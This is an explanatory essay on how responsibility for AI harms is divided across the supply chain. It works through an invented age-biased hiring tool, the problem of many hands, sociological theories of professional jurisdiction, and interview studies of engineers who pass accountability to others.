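# Who holds responsibility for safety across the AI supply chain, from data work to deployment

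## Who takes part in making an AI system, and what does "responsible" mean?

An AI system is software that has learned from data how to do a task, such as transcribing speech or sorting job applications. Most come from several organisations. Some firms collect or label data, some train models, some adapt those models or build them into products, and others use the products. A system's AI supply chain is the network of organisations and workers whose data, models, tools and services go into it. Those closer to making the data and models are upstream, and those closer to using the finished system are downstream. When the system harms someone, it is often unclear who in the chain should have prevented it.

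This division of labour is fairly recent. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes early machine learning as work that one organisation, often one researcher, did from end to end. Data work was among the early parts to split off. Researchers published datasets for others to train on, such as the image collection ImageNet, and services like Mechanical Turk sold labelling. Researchers also developed methods for adapting models that others had trained. The shift sped up after 2022, with large models that almost any firm could build on. Hopkins and colleagues see the split as a sign of a maturing industry, since specialists cut costs, but it leaves no single party in control of the whole.

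### Five stages and one example

In an invented case, a large retailer gets thousands of applications for shop jobs. It buys a tool that ranks the applicants, and its managers interview only the people near the top of the list. After some months, a manager notices that the tool ranks older applicants below younger ones with similar records.

Work on that tool starts with data collection and labelling. A data worker is a person who writes, labels, ranks or checks the data used to train or test a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of general-purpose AI, describes how developers and data workers collect raw material, clean it and convert it into a form a model can learn from. Much of it comes from the internet, and teams filter out duplicates and harmful content. For this tool, the data workers are employees of a contractor. They receive short summaries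 of CVs and written instructions, score each summary for how well it presents the candidate, and return the scores without being told what they are for.

The contractor's customer is a model developer. The developer's first and largest training stage is pretraining, in which a model learns from a very large body of data. Training adjusts a huge set of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, until the model predicts that data well. The developer then trains the model further on the contractor's scores, so that its answers come closer to what people rate highly. The result is a general-purpose model (also called a foundation model), which others can adapt to many tasks. The developer can keep the weights private and sell access through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to the model. Or it can publish the weights, which makes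 them open weights and lets anyone run or change the model.

A software firm takes this model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further to change how it behaves. The firm trains it on ten years of its customers' hiring decisions, so a model that could write about anything now scores job applicants. The firm also builds the model into a product that reads CV files and displays a ranked list, which makes it an integrator as well as a fine-tuner. In other chains, two separate companies do these jobs. The retailer, last in the chain, receives a finished product and changes little beyond a few settings, such as how many names to show. It uses the product to make decisions about people. EU law calls an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work a deployer, though some authors give that name to the integrator.

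In real projects, the stages often overlap and repeat, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and the number of firms varies. *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains* (Brown, 2023) distinguishes systems that an organisation builds in-house, systems that call another firm's model through an API, and systems that a supplier builds or fine-tunes for a customer. Brown also points out that information has to travel in both directions. A retailer may need to know how its supplier built the tool to meet its own legal duties, and it needs a way to report faults to whoever can fix them. Small firms that sell directly to customers may lack the power or the access to deal with every risk themselves.

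The age skew could have come from any of the stages. The data workers may have preferred summaries that sounded energetic. The internet text may link age with slowness, or the ten years of hiring records may favour the young. The retailer made the effect worse by reading only the top of the list.

These contributions are technically hard to separate afterwards. Hopkins and colleagues compare AI components to the ingredients of a blended soup rather than to Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when joined. Someone who has only the finished ranking model cannot easily work out what each earlier dataset or model added to it. Components may also interact in ways the software firm cannot notice. If the same CVs went into both the developer's data and the firm's own, the model may be overconfident about similar people, and the firm would not know to check. Researchers call the point beyond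 which a party cannot see who contributes, or what they do, its accountability horizon. The firm also cannot always repair what it inherits. In experiments by Hopkins and colleagues, fairness choices in the upstream model changed the trade-off between fairness and performance in the models fine-tuned from it.

### Why the chain is a network

The hiring case has four parties in a line. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, November 2026) shows the size and shape of the real supply chain. It starts from 36 model developers, among them OpenAI, DeepMind, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, and uses Google searches on each one's partnerships and deals, month by month from November 2022 to October 2026. A language model then recorded every relationship it found in the pages, such as who supplies, funds, owns or regulates whom. More than 13,000 documents yielded about 9,700 organisations.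 A stricter version of the map leaves out organisations that appear fewer than three times and relationships that are unclear or have ended. It has 4,520 actors and 37,472 links. A relationship that recurs in several months counts once for each month, so the number of distinct pairs is lower.

The links between companies in the AI supply chain can form loops. Scale AI, a data-labelling company, prepared training data for Meta, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI for a 49% stake, which made it both a customer and a part-owner of a firm that worked for its competitors. Google also sells cloud computing to Meta. Cen and colleagues observe that "upstream" and "downstream" lose their clear meaning in a loop like this.

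Data can also travel in loops. Hopkins and colleagues describe a firm that writes articles with a language model, whose developer then scrapes those articles to train the next version. The retailer could likewise become a supplier to its own supplier if the software firm fine-tunes next year's tool on this year's hires. The older people the retailer never interviewed would then be missing from the records used to train the tool to recognize a good employee.

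The network is also lopsided, with the best-connected tenth of companies accounting for about 80% of the company ties that Cen and colleagues counted. Ties do not measure revenue or market power, but the figure suggests that a flaw in one popular model could reach many products.

The relationships on the map look fairly reliable, but the gaps are a bigger worry. The researchers checked 50 relationships by hand against the original pages. Forty-five were right on every point, one had the wrong status, and in four cases they could not check the source. The searches covered only public pages in English that Google indexes, they ran from a single location in San Francisco, and paywalls blocked some of the results. Confidential contracts do not appear, and about 80% of the monthly links rest on one document. Because the search began with large model developers, coverage is densest around them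 and probably thin at both ends of the chain. The retailer's small software supplier might well be missing. The map covers organisations, so the people who scored the CV summaries would appear, if at all, only under their employer's name.

### Five meanings of "responsible"

The question of who is responsible for the older applicants' lost interviews contains several questions. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) separates four of them, following the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart: who caused the outcome, whose role it was to deal with it, who is morally to blame, and who is legally liable. The paper treats accountability as part of the moral question, but it should be a separate one, because a party can owe people an explanation without having done anything wrong.

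A party has caused the harm if it is one of the causes, even if it is not the main one. Porter and colleagues suggest using a test that lawyers call NESS, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that are together sufficient for the outcome. Suppose the software firm's hiring records favoured young people and the retailer interviewed only the top twenty applicants. Together, these facts were enough to shut out older applicants, but neither was enough alone, so both firms are causes.

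The NESS test is more useful when either firm's contribution would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose the developer's model already marked older people down far enough to lose them the interview, and the software firm's records would have done the same without it. Under the everyday test, a party caused the harm only if it would not have happened *but for* that party's act. Neither firm meets that condition, so neither counts as a cause, which seems absurd. Under NESS both are causes, because each one's contribution was necessary to a set of conditions that would have been sufficient without the other's. The drawback is that NESS counts a great many parties as causes, and the data workers may well be among them.

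Responsibility can also mean having the task of preventing future harm. Porter and colleagues call this role-responsibility, which covers the jobs and the moral and legal duties that come with a position. They propose that the assignment should be clear and suit the context, that the party should be able to carry it out with the support it has, and that it should not conflict with the party's other duties. Telling the data workers to prevent age bias in hiring would fail because they never see the hiring tool. Telling an engineer at the software firm to prevent it and also to ship by Friday might fail because the two duties conflict. The software firm as a whole is a more plausible candidate, and so is the retailer, which can compare the tool's rankings with its actual applicants. It is also quite possible that nobody in the chain has the task. Occupations claim some kinds of work and reject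 others, and sociologists call an occupation's recognised control over a kind of work its jurisdiction.

In *Designing Responsibility*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson (2017) sets out the standard view that people are morally to blame for an outcome if they helped to cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. Ignorance does not excuse someone who chose not to know or was negligent, and a manager need not have foreseen the exact mistake, only that mistakes of that kind were likely. A firm that trains a model on old hiring decisions ought to expect the model to reproduce the preferences behind them. The data workers have a much better excuse, because they did not know what their scores were for. Thompson treats the claim of compulsion, "I had no choice", as a complaint about having few options, which still leaves room to judge what someone did with those options. Perhaps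 the retailer could not afford to have people read every application, but it could have had them read a sample.

Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems cannot choose to act differently, so they are not moral agents and cannot take any of the blame, while companies can be blamed through the people in them.

Responsibility can also mean a duty to explain oneself. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) takes its account of this duty from the political scientist Mark Bovens, who defines accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum can question the actor, judge the answers and sometimes impose a penalty. A regulator, a journalist or the injured person can be a forum. In the hiring case, a rejected applicant knows only the retailer, so the retailer has to answer first, and it may have little idea why the tool produced its ranking.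 Cooper and colleagues also ask whether an actor owes an answer to the one person harmed or to the whole group that the system put at higher risk.

Liability, finally, is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty. The law of a given place decides who is liable, and that party may not be responsible in any of the other senses. Porter and colleagues make causation a condition of liability. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on AI in safety-critical systems, allows an exception: a party can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm, as employers sometimes are for their staff. A court might therefore order the retailer to pay for the software firm's mistake. Debates about AI often start with liability. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, people frequently conflate responsibility with liability and so overlook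 its other useful aspects, such as answerability.

### The problem of many hands

A long list of contributors creates a difficulty that predates modern AI. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute in so many ways to what a government does that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible for the result. Thompson preferred to ask what each person caused and whether they acted of their own will. He thought the usual approaches, blaming whoever is at the top or blaming the group as a whole, both distort the idea of responsibility.

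That approach rules out a common excuse: "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." The software firm could say this, since a competitor would have sold the retailer a similar tool. But if the excuse works for the software firm, it also works for the competitor and for every other firm in the same position, which leaves no one responsible. Thompson concludes that it cannot be valid for any of them.

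Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing in 1996, in an article that Cooper and colleagues revisit. She observed that the immediate cause of a mishap is often far removed from the decisions that led to it. For example, a store manager might skip an older applicant because of a choice about training data that someone at another company made. Nissenbaum found many hands at several levels. A company may have no one who is responsible for all the decisions about a product. Different groups write different parts of it, often using code from outside. The product also depends on other software, and sometimes on hardware, that can fail in its own ways. Cooper and colleagues add that a machine-learning system often contains a pretrained model that is itself the work of many hands. They nonetheless think that tracing a harm back through such a model is a technical challenge people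 can meet.

Whether tracing would be enough depends on how the problem is defined. In a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands*, the philosopher Ibo van de Poel and his co-authors define it more strictly, as a case in which a group can reasonably bear moral responsibility for an outcome although none of its members can. In one version of the hiring case, everyone behaves tolerably well. The data workers follow their instructions. The developer advises against using its model for hiring without further tests. The software firm tests for sex and race but does not think of age, and the retailer relies on the test report. Perfect records would show many small contributions, perhaps none bad enough to justify blaming the contributor for what happened to the applicants.

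Thompson later proposed appointing overseers in advance to watch how an organisation works and correct weaknesses in its structure, so that someone is responsible for a later failure even when many people contributed to it. The overseers should be independent and know the organisation well, but these requirements conflict because inside knowledge tends to come from friends and colleagues in the organisation. He admits the irony of addressing the problem of too many hands by adding more. His proposal also requires someone with the authority to appoint the overseers. A government can do that for its agencies and a board for its company, but the contractor, the developer, the software firm and the retailer have no common superior, and each may have a contract only with the firms directly before and after it in the supply chain.

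## How do occupations settle whose job something is?

No one has authority over all the firms in the hiring case, so no one can assign one of them the job of checking for age bias. Occupations often divide up work without such an authority. Doctors, clergy and social workers, for example, each came to have work in the care of troubled people that the other two left to them, though no single authority assigned it. Sociologists have studied how this happens, mostly in old professions such as medicine and law. The match with the AI supply chain is imperfect because the chain consists largely of firms, but firms act through people who have occupations. In the hiring case, these people include the software firm's machine-learning engineers, the retailer's recruiters, employment lawyers, and perhaps occupational psychologists, who design and test methods of selecting staff.

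### Competing for a problem

The best-known account is the sociologist Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988). Abbott compared professions in nineteenth- and twentieth-century England, France and America and treated them as one system, whereas most earlier research followed one profession at a time and listed the steps by which it rose, such as founding a school or winning a licence. If one group fully controls a kind of work, the others are shut out of it, so when one profession gains work, another usually loses it. When a profession abandons some of its work, neighbouring professions can take it over.

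Abbott divides professional work into diagnosis, inference and treatment. In diagnosis, a practitioner sorts a client's trouble into one of the profession's categories. Treatment is what practitioners do about troubles in that category. Inference is the reasoning they need to get from diagnosis to treatment when the connection is not obvious.

Occupations may diagnose the age skew in the retailer's rankings differently. An engineer may see a flaw in the training data and want to retrain the model. A psychologist may ask whether the scores predict how well people do the job, and a lawyer may see unlawful discrimination. Each would recommend a treatment that their own occupation can supply, so the occupation whose diagnosis the others accept has a good chance of getting the work.

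A profession's hold on its work depends partly on how much inference the work needs. If the step from diagnosis to treatment is routine, cheaper workers or machines can take it over. If practitioners cannot give any general reasons for what they do, outsiders begin to doubt their expertise. Comparing how often a tool selects older and younger applicants is simple arithmetic for anyone who has the data, so on this account no occupation should expect to keep that task for long. Deciding how large a difference is acceptable and what to change takes much more judgement, and an occupation could build a lasting claim on that.

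A claim also needs an audience, which Abbott says can be the legal system, the public or the workplace. Legal claims are the most precise and the slowest to change, since they depend on statutes and courts. Public claims rest on a simplified picture of what a profession does. In the workplace, the division of work is much less clear, because whoever is present and able tends to do what needs doing. A nurse on a night shift may do tasks officially reserved for doctors, having learned them by watching. The software firm's product manager might likewise end up testing for bias because the engineers are busy, without any law or job description recording it as part of the job.

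### How the disputes end

A profession that wins outright gets full control of the work. Abbott also describes compromises. One group may work under another's direction, as nurses long did under doctors. Two groups may split a task into interdependent parts, with neither in charge. A group may win only the right to advise on, interpret or partly modify what another does. Groups may also do much the same work for different clients.

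Applied to the check for age bias, the settlements would look something like this:

| Settlement | Who would check the tool | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Full control | The software firm's engineers define, test and correct age bias. | They may never see the retailer's real applicants. |
| Subordination | The retailer's recruiters run checks that the engineers wrote. | Recruiters may notice a problem that the checks do not cover and have no authority to act on it. |
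| Divided labour | Engineers test before the sale, and recruiters monitor results afterwards. | Each group may assume that the other looked at age. |
| Advisory control | An employment lawyer reviews the tool and recommends changes. | The engineers can ignore the advice. |
| Division by client | Psychologists check the tool for large retailers, and engineers do so for small shops. | Applicants to small shops may get a weaker check. |

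Divided labour is probably the most sensible of these, because the engineers can change the model and the recruiters can see its effects. But it also needs the most communication, and the two groups here work for different companies. Advisory control is the easiest to set up, since the engineers give up very little, but Abbott thought it unstable. A group that gains the right to advise may be on its way to taking over the work, and a group that has been losing control may keep an advisory role for a while as the last of its control.

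One of the book's long historical cases is about who dealt with personal problems in the United States, such as unhappiness, nervousness and family troubles. In the nineteenth century people mostly took them to the clergy. After the Civil War, neurologists began to describe many of the same complaints as nervous disorders, such as neurasthenia, and to prescribe physical treatments, such as rest. Psychiatrists had worked mainly in asylums, but in the early twentieth century more of them moved into outpatient work and took an interest in everyday difficulties. Freud's ideas then gave them a general theory in which ordinary unhappiness and severe illness had related causes.

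The clergy kept their legal right to counsel people, and many parishioners still came to them. Abbott attributes their weakness to having developed little systematic knowledge of personal problems as such. When some clergy tried to improve pastoral counselling in the 1920s and after, they borrowed heavily from psychiatry, and so accepted another profession's diagnosis of their own parishioners. Psychiatrists' control was also incomplete, since they competed with social workers over treating mentally ill patients. *The System of Professions* also covers this contest, and *The professions as an object of study* (2008) uses it to illustrate the theory.

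Something similar could happen to recruiters, who have long experience of judging applicants but little theory of it. If they come to describe unfairness only in the engineers' terms, for instance as a gap between two error rates, they will find it hard to argue that the engineers have missed something.

### Drawing the line in public

Before an occupation can claim or refuse a task, its members have to describe their work. Boundary work is what people say and do to mark some tasks as theirs and others as not theirs. *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (Gieryn, 1983) introduced the term for how scientists describe science to the public in ways that set it apart from other activities. Gieryn asked how scientists draw this line in practice and what they gain by it, whereas philosophers had long tried to find what makes science unique.

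One of his cases is John Tyndall, a physicist who campaigned for science in Victorian England and competed with the clergy and engineers for public respect and money. Tyndall described science as practical and based on observable facts when he argued against the clergy, but as theoretical and worth pursuing for its own sake when he argued against engineers and mechanics, who had a good claim to be practical themselves. He did not always win. From 1866 he advised the Board of Trade on lighting lighthouses and argued for more basic research, but the Board preferred its engineers' advice, and he resigned in protest in 1882.

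Gieryn identifies three aims that boundary work can serve. The first is expansion into work that another occupation claims, as with Tyndall. The second is monopolization, which Gieryn later calls expulsion. Members keep authority for themselves by labelling rivals as amateurs or frauds, as anatomists in early nineteenth-century Edinburgh did to the phrenologists, who claimed to read character from the shape of the skull. The third is protecting the group's autonomy, which members do by blaming outsiders for bad consequences.

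Gieryn illustrates the third aim with a dispute over military secrets. In 1982 some US officials feared that the Soviet Union was using open American research to build weapons, and the Department of Defense blocked about 150 of the 626 papers due at an optical engineering conference. A panel of the National Academy of Sciences replied that university research produces basic knowledge rather than know-how for building things. It argued that leaks came mostly from elsewhere, such as equipment sales and espionage, so the government should leave university research alone. In the same report, the panel told legislators that basic research was essential to technological progress and hinted that it deserved more money. The panel thus linked university science to technology when discussing its benefits but separated the two when discussing harms.

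A model developer can easily take the same position. Its sales staff may tell the software firm that the model is excellent at assessing written applications. After a complaint about age bias, its lawyers may say that it makes a general-purpose tool and that hiring is the customer's business. Both statements can be true, because a general-purpose model can also be good at assessing applications. Gieryn refuses to accuse Tyndall or the panel of bad faith for a similar reason: science really is both pure and applied, and people choose whichever true description helps them at the time. Not every such disclaimer is a lie, so a better test is whether the developer draws the line between its job and the customer's in the same place when it sells the model and when it answers complaints.

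Gieryn's evidence is three cases he chose to illustrate the idea. They show that scientists drew their boundaries flexibly, but are much weaker evidence that their talk changed anything, since public money for British science grew in the decades after Tyndall's death for many reasons.

### Licence, mandate and dirty work

The Chicago sociologist Everett Hughes distinguished between an occupation's licence and its mandate. A licence is society's permission to do things that other people may not do, such as cutting into a patient's body. It can be a legal document or just a general understanding. Members of an occupation claim a mandate when they also claim the right to tell others how to behave in matters connected with the work.

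Mandates vary widely in reach. In *Licence and Mandate*, Hughes places workers who can only get other people to stand back and give them some room at the low end. Doctors have a much wider mandate because they also set the working conditions of nurses, technicians and many others in a hospital. A person responsible for the safety of the ranking tool would need a mandate more like the doctor's, with power over how engineers train the model and how recruiters use it. A company can appoint a safety lead whose mandate only lets them write reports without interference.

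Hughes also wrote about dirty work, the tasks in an occupation that its members find disgusting, degrading or at odds with how they like to see themselves. He thought every occupation has some. Members often try to pass these tasks down to people with lower status, and a group tends to shed them as its own status rises. For example, nurses who took on more medical work handed some cleaning and bodily care to aides.

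Whether a task counts as dirty depends on what it means to the people doing it. A surgeon handles blood without losing dignity because doing so is part of an admired role. Reading hundreds of rejected CVs to check whether a tool treats people unfairly isn't disgusting, but an engineer who likes to build things might still see it as clerical. A civil rights lawyer preparing a case might be proud to do the same reading.

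### Drawings and machines

Workers also argue over jurisdiction through the objects they use. Beth Bechky (2003), in *Object Lessons*, studied engineers, technicians and assemblers at a company that made equipment for semiconductor factories. The engineers produced the official drawings of each machine and guarded the right to change them. The assemblers built the machines and often knew where a drawing was unclear or wrong, but this knowledge gave them less authority than the drawings gave the engineers. The technicians worked between the two groups and could use both the drawings and the machines. Bechky argues that such objects help people solve problems and also show whose knowledge has authority.

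The hiring case has similar objects. The data workers cannot change their written instructions, even if they notice that the scoring favours youthful language. The developer decides who may examine the model's weights. The retailer's recruiters can use a settings page to choose how many names to show, but not to change the ranking criteria. If the recruiters have no way to mark a ranking as wrong and send it back, they are worse off than the assemblers, who could at least take the drawing to an engineer.

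### Safety staff in a university's laboratories

Most of this research is about groups that want the work, or at least want to control it. *Governing the gap* (Huising and Silbey, 2011) examines safety rules that applied to everyone and that few people wanted to spend time on. The study took place at a large American research university, which the paper calls Eastern University. It had more than 500 laboratories that used chemicals, biological materials and radioactive substances. From 2001 to 2007, a team of ethnographers watched meetings and laboratory work, interviewed staff, collected documents and ran surveys. They then followed more than 30 questions about the rules, from when someone first raised each one until people settled on an answer.

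In 1999 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) spent five days inspecting the university and recorded more than 3,000 violations. Nearly all were minor, and the university had never had a spill or a toxic release. The inspectors mainly complained that laboratories followed no common practice and that nobody could tell who was responsible for what. In a legal settlement, the university promised to build a management system for laboratory safety.

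Until then, specialists in areas such as radiation and biological hazards had handled compliance more or less as they saw fit. The new system formally moved the responsibility to the research scientists and their departments. It also created the job of safety coordinator to keep each department's laboratories within the rules from day to day. The coordinators had some laboratory experience but much less expertise than the specialists.

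A dispute over jurisdiction followed, much as Abbott would expect. Most of the specialists treated the coordinators as unqualified intruders and ignored them when they could. One biosafety specialist doubted that a coordinator could ever do the specialist's job. The specialists wrote manuals and checklists, but these were little help to a newcomer. One item was whether chemicals were stored "appropriately when not in use", with neither condition defined. A coordinator wanted to know how much space a corridor needed to count as clear, but the specialist judged each corridor individually and gave no number. Meanwhile, scientists worried that a city inspector would empty their building, as had recently happened to another one, and ruin their experiments.

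The coordinators, for example, had conflicting advice about whether blood, bleach and chemical waste could go down a laboratory sink. An administrator had set up weekly meetings, partly so that they could complain about scientists in confidence, and there they began to compare what each had heard. Then they asked anyone who might know, including scientists, the facilities department, staff at other universities and one coordinator's spouse.

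The coordinators found that many scientists believed a treatment system in the basement purified whatever they poured away. One coordinator called this "alchemy in the basement". The belief had once been true in some buildings. One old building had treated its waste water, and some from the 1960s had tanks of limestone chips to neutralise acids. Later renovations removed some tanks and disconnected others. Scientists kept their habits when they moved to new laboratories, and younger colleagues copied them. The specialists knew about the drains and had adjusted their advice to each building, but they had not explained why the advice differed. No single person could have told the coordinators all of this.

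The coordinators decided on one standard rule, with room for local exceptions. A sticker above the sinks listed 11 categories of substance that could go down the drain, and everything else had to go into bottles for collection. The specialists objected that one list could not be right for every laboratory and would create unnecessary waste. The coordinators agreed that the rule was imperfect, but thought a slightly overcautious rule that everyone followed would work better than precise advice that few people understood. Huising and Silbey call this approach relational regulation. Staff accept that practice will never match the rules exactly, and they use their knowledge of how people and units depend on each other to keep practice close to the rules.

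The EPA returned in the seventh year after the settlement and declared the university compliant. It accepted some lapses because the university could now detect and respond to them. This is decent evidence that the coordinators improved compliance and made it clearer who did what. But the university had no record of spills or releases before the changes, so we can't tell whether the coordinators prevented accidents. The study also covers only one institution, which the researchers chose partly because its leaders were committed and had money to spend.

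Huising and Silbey think this kind of work requires inspectors who will come back, unscheduled time, and managers who do not supervise every detail. Even under these conditions, the work was fragile. Some coordinators never joined the group, and several of those soon left the university. Senior managers noticed that the most active coordinators were good at their jobs but attributed this to individual talent. They did not see the weekly collaboration behind it, so they could easily have cut the time that made it possible.

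The basement belief has a close parallel in the hiring case. The software firm may assume that the developer has already removed age bias from the model, perhaps because an earlier model from the same developer passed a test for it. The retailer may assume the same about the software firm. Someone would have to trace what each party did, as the coordinators traced the pipes. But the coordinators all worked for one university and could approach almost anyone there. A retailer's employee who asks to see the developer's training records will probably be refused.

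### Work that people try to avoid

Abbott's theory is mainly about groups that compete for work because it brings money and standing. Safety work often brings delays and arguments with colleagues, and engineers sometimes say openly that it belongs to someone else. If nobody wants the work, a theory about competition might seem to explain little about it.

The objection is only partly right, because "safety work" covers tasks of very different status. An engineer who invents a new way of testing for bias may publish it and become known for it, but running the same test on every later version of the product will impress hardly anyone. Abbott's account fits the first kind of task quite closely, and occupations may well compete for it.

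Abbott also addresses the second kind. He observed that professionals most respect colleagues whose work is purest, meaning least mixed up with the confusion of clients' lives. Ambitious members therefore move away from the front-line problems that the public thinks the profession exists to solve, and others take over that work. Hughes's idea of dirty work implies that those others are likely to have less standing. At Eastern University, the scientists, who had the most standing, held official responsibility, while coordinators with far less standing did much of the daily work. An AI company could divide its work the same way, with a senior engineer's name on the policy and a junior analyst running the tests.

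Abbott's theory risks explaining too much. A follower of Abbott can say that a task brings status if a group claims it, and that it doesn't if the group refuses it. The theory is more useful when it makes a prediction that could fail. It suggests that routine checks will gradually move to people with less power unless someone outside, such as a regulator or a large customer, makes the consequences of neglecting them more serious. If a company's most respected engineers kept doing routine checks for years without such pressure, that would be evidence against the theory.

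### Jobs without a licence

Most AI roles also lack the institutions that Abbott and Hughes took for granted in medicine and law. People generally need no licence to train or fine-tune a model, and no professional body can strike them off for doing it badly. An engineer who refuses to release an untested tool has no professional rule to cite, and the employer can ask a colleague to release it instead.

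This removes much of the legal arena from the theory but leaves the other two. Job titles, public statements and daily habits still determine who does what. These are easier to change than a statute, so a company that assigns bias testing to one team this year can close that team next year. Employers also matter more than they did for independent doctors or lawyers. Abbott allowed for this by counting new technologies and large organisations among the forces that create and destroy professional work.

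A study of the Dutch police shows how such work can move when no formal rule assigns it. In *In the Land of the Blind, the One-Eyed Man Is King*, Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva (2022) spent 31 months following the introduction of an algorithm that predicted crime. Intelligence officers were given the task of passing its predictions on to police managers. At first they only relayed the predictions, but then they began to interpret them, although they could not find out how the algorithm had produced them. Eventually they chose what to pass on and replaced predictions with their own judgement. The study was mainly about how knowledge travels between groups, but it also bears on jurisdiction, because the officers gained influence from the fact that nobody could explain the algorithm.

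The retailer's recruiters could end up in the same position. They might start by forwarding the top twenty names and later quietly add older applicants whom the tool had ranked too low. This might help those applicants, but it would also hide the fault from the software firm, which would receive no complaint from the retailer, and other retailers would keep using the same tool.

Profession theory is weakest when the occupations work for different companies. Two occupations in a hospital can argue for years and adjust to each other, but the software firm and the retailer may decide only once who does what, in a contract their lawyers write. A clause might make the retailer responsible for checking that its use of the tool is fair, and the recruiters might not know the clause exists. In Abbott's terms, the software firm would have given up part of its jurisdiction, but it would still hold the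 test data and the knowledge needed to do the checking.

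## Do AI engineers think safety is their job?

A contract can make the retailer responsible for checking the hiring tool, but engineers at the software firm and the model developer still make many of the choices that affect older applicants. They are more likely to look for age bias unprompted if they see it as their job. Researchers have asked engineers about this kind of responsibility since at least 2019, and many have said it belongs to someone else.

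For *Dislocated Accountabilities in the AI Supply Chain*, Widder and Nafus (2022) interviewed 27 people who build AI. The participants included employees of eight companies, from small startups to multinationals with more than 100,000 workers. Four were researchers at three universities, and seven contributed to open-source projects. Widder and Nafus recruited them through public email addresses, existing contacts, paid recruitment services and referrals from other participants. All but one identified as men. Most interviews lasted about an hour.

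The participants readily agreed that AI can harm people, but they almost always thought dealing with the harm was the job of someone outside their team.

### Why they passed the question on

Some participants said they had no control over what others did with their work. A university researcher who had developed a new way to optimise models was pleased that its possible uses were almost endless, and could think of no misuse specific to it. Another participant compared himself to someone who builds pipe-making equipment, whose customer uses it to make pipe that ends up as a gun barrel. On open-source projects, people pointed out that the whole idea is to let others do what they like with the code.

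Others lacked the knowledge they needed. A student was building software to detect cancer in X-ray images without knowing what the X-ray machine looked like or how it gathered the data. An engineer struggled with a privacy questionnaire that asked how the company secured its storage, because the IT department handled that.

Many had not been told to do the work. One participant had no time in his week for responsible AI because nobody above him had told him to worry about it. A user-experience researcher thought his conversations with customers would help in filling out his company's ethics assessment, but the form usually went to software engineers. Another man learned from an announcement that executives had cancelled two of his team's large contracts on ethical grounds. He agreed with the decision but wished he could have taken part in it. The employers of these last two had not offered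 them responsibility, so it would be unfair to say they refused it.

Engineers nearer to the final product do not always accept responsibility for safety. One engineer in the middle of the chain, who assembled machine-translation demos from existing parts, knew that translations can be biased. He expected the next engineer to know it too, and thought that final responsibility lay with the client who deployed the service. Further downstream, a technical lead who made virtual-reality software for defence clients worried about flaws that would make his company look bad. But he was glad that program managers stood between him and the users, and he wanted to join fewer customer conversations.

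### How modularity hides both ends of the chain

Widder and Nafus connect these answers to modularity, the practice of building software from self-contained components. Programmers have worked this way since the 1970s. Each component has an interface, which specifies what the component accepts and returns. In the hiring tool, one component might accept the text of a CV and return a score from 0 to 100. The engineer who builds the ranked list needs to know only that. The interface is designed to hide everything else, so the scoring team can retrain its model without anyone having to rewrite the list.

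It also hides where the score came from. The engineer who builds the list sees only a number, and can't tell from it that data workers preferred energetic summaries or that ten years of hiring records favoured young applicants. The scoring team sees only the text of CVs, so it doesn't know whether a manager will read every application or stop after the top twenty. Each component can do what its interface specifies, and pass every test of it, while the finished tool shuts out older applicants.

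Modularity lets people work on what they know best and, according to some research, makes software easier to repair, though Widder and Nafus call the evidence mixed. An interface can also include information relevant to harm. The scoring team could supply a record of its training data and of the age groups on which it tested the model. Modularity makes that record easy to leave out, but the team still chooses whether to include it.

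Widder and Nafus use "modularity" to mean a set of beliefs as well as a technique. Engineers come to think that knowing little about their suppliers and customers is good practice. This belief fits machine learning less well than ordinary software, because datasets and models blend together in a way that Hopkins and colleagues compared to soup.

Growth can also make it harder for developers to know who uses their product. One participant knew all his current clients and was confident that none did anything harmful, but he expected to lose track of them once the product went public and had perhaps 10,000 clients.

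### The work they did take on

Privacy and bias were partial exceptions. Nearly half the participants mentioned privacy laws or similar rules, and scandals over face recognition had made bias a common topic at work. Teams could also treat both as self-contained technical tasks. One researcher on military AI was interested in measurable biases inside a weapon but less concerned about bias in whom the customers chose to target.

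Work that did not fit into a component often went to people with lower status, as Hughes's idea of dirty work predicts. One team had a contractor write its first model card, a document that describes what a model is for and where it performs badly. A woman on another project felt stuck with the administrative steps before a release that nobody else wanted to do.

Yet some participants had more influence than talk of lost control suggests. One team made software for face detection, which finds faces in a picture without identifying anyone. The team removed parts that would have made it easy to turn the software into a system for recognising people. Others could still build such a system, but they would have to do more of the work themselves.

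A client asked another company for a system to track garment workers on video. An engineer there watched the footage and saw people working from six in the morning until nine at night. She realised the system would report them for taking a break. Her team kept delaying the project until the client left. She may have been the only person at the company who had looked closely at the data.

### Located accountability

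As an alternative, Widder and Nafus turn to the anthropologist Lucy Suchman, who worked for twenty years in a multinational technology company. In *Located Accountabilities in Technology Production* (2000), Suchman criticises "design from nowhere", in which designers treat a product as a finished object for users anywhere and overlook their own part in how people will use it. She also describes "detached intimacy", in which engineers become so absorbed in their own laboratory, profession and employer that they seldom meet anyone who might seriously challenge what they do.

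Suchman's idea of located accountability starts from the fact that each person sees only part of a system from their position. Suchman accepts that, in some real sense, no single person is responsible for the outcome of collective work, and thinks designers' control over technology is largely an illusion. But people are still accountable for what they can see and what they build. They should find out how their work connects with other people's and keep asking how to proceed responsibly.

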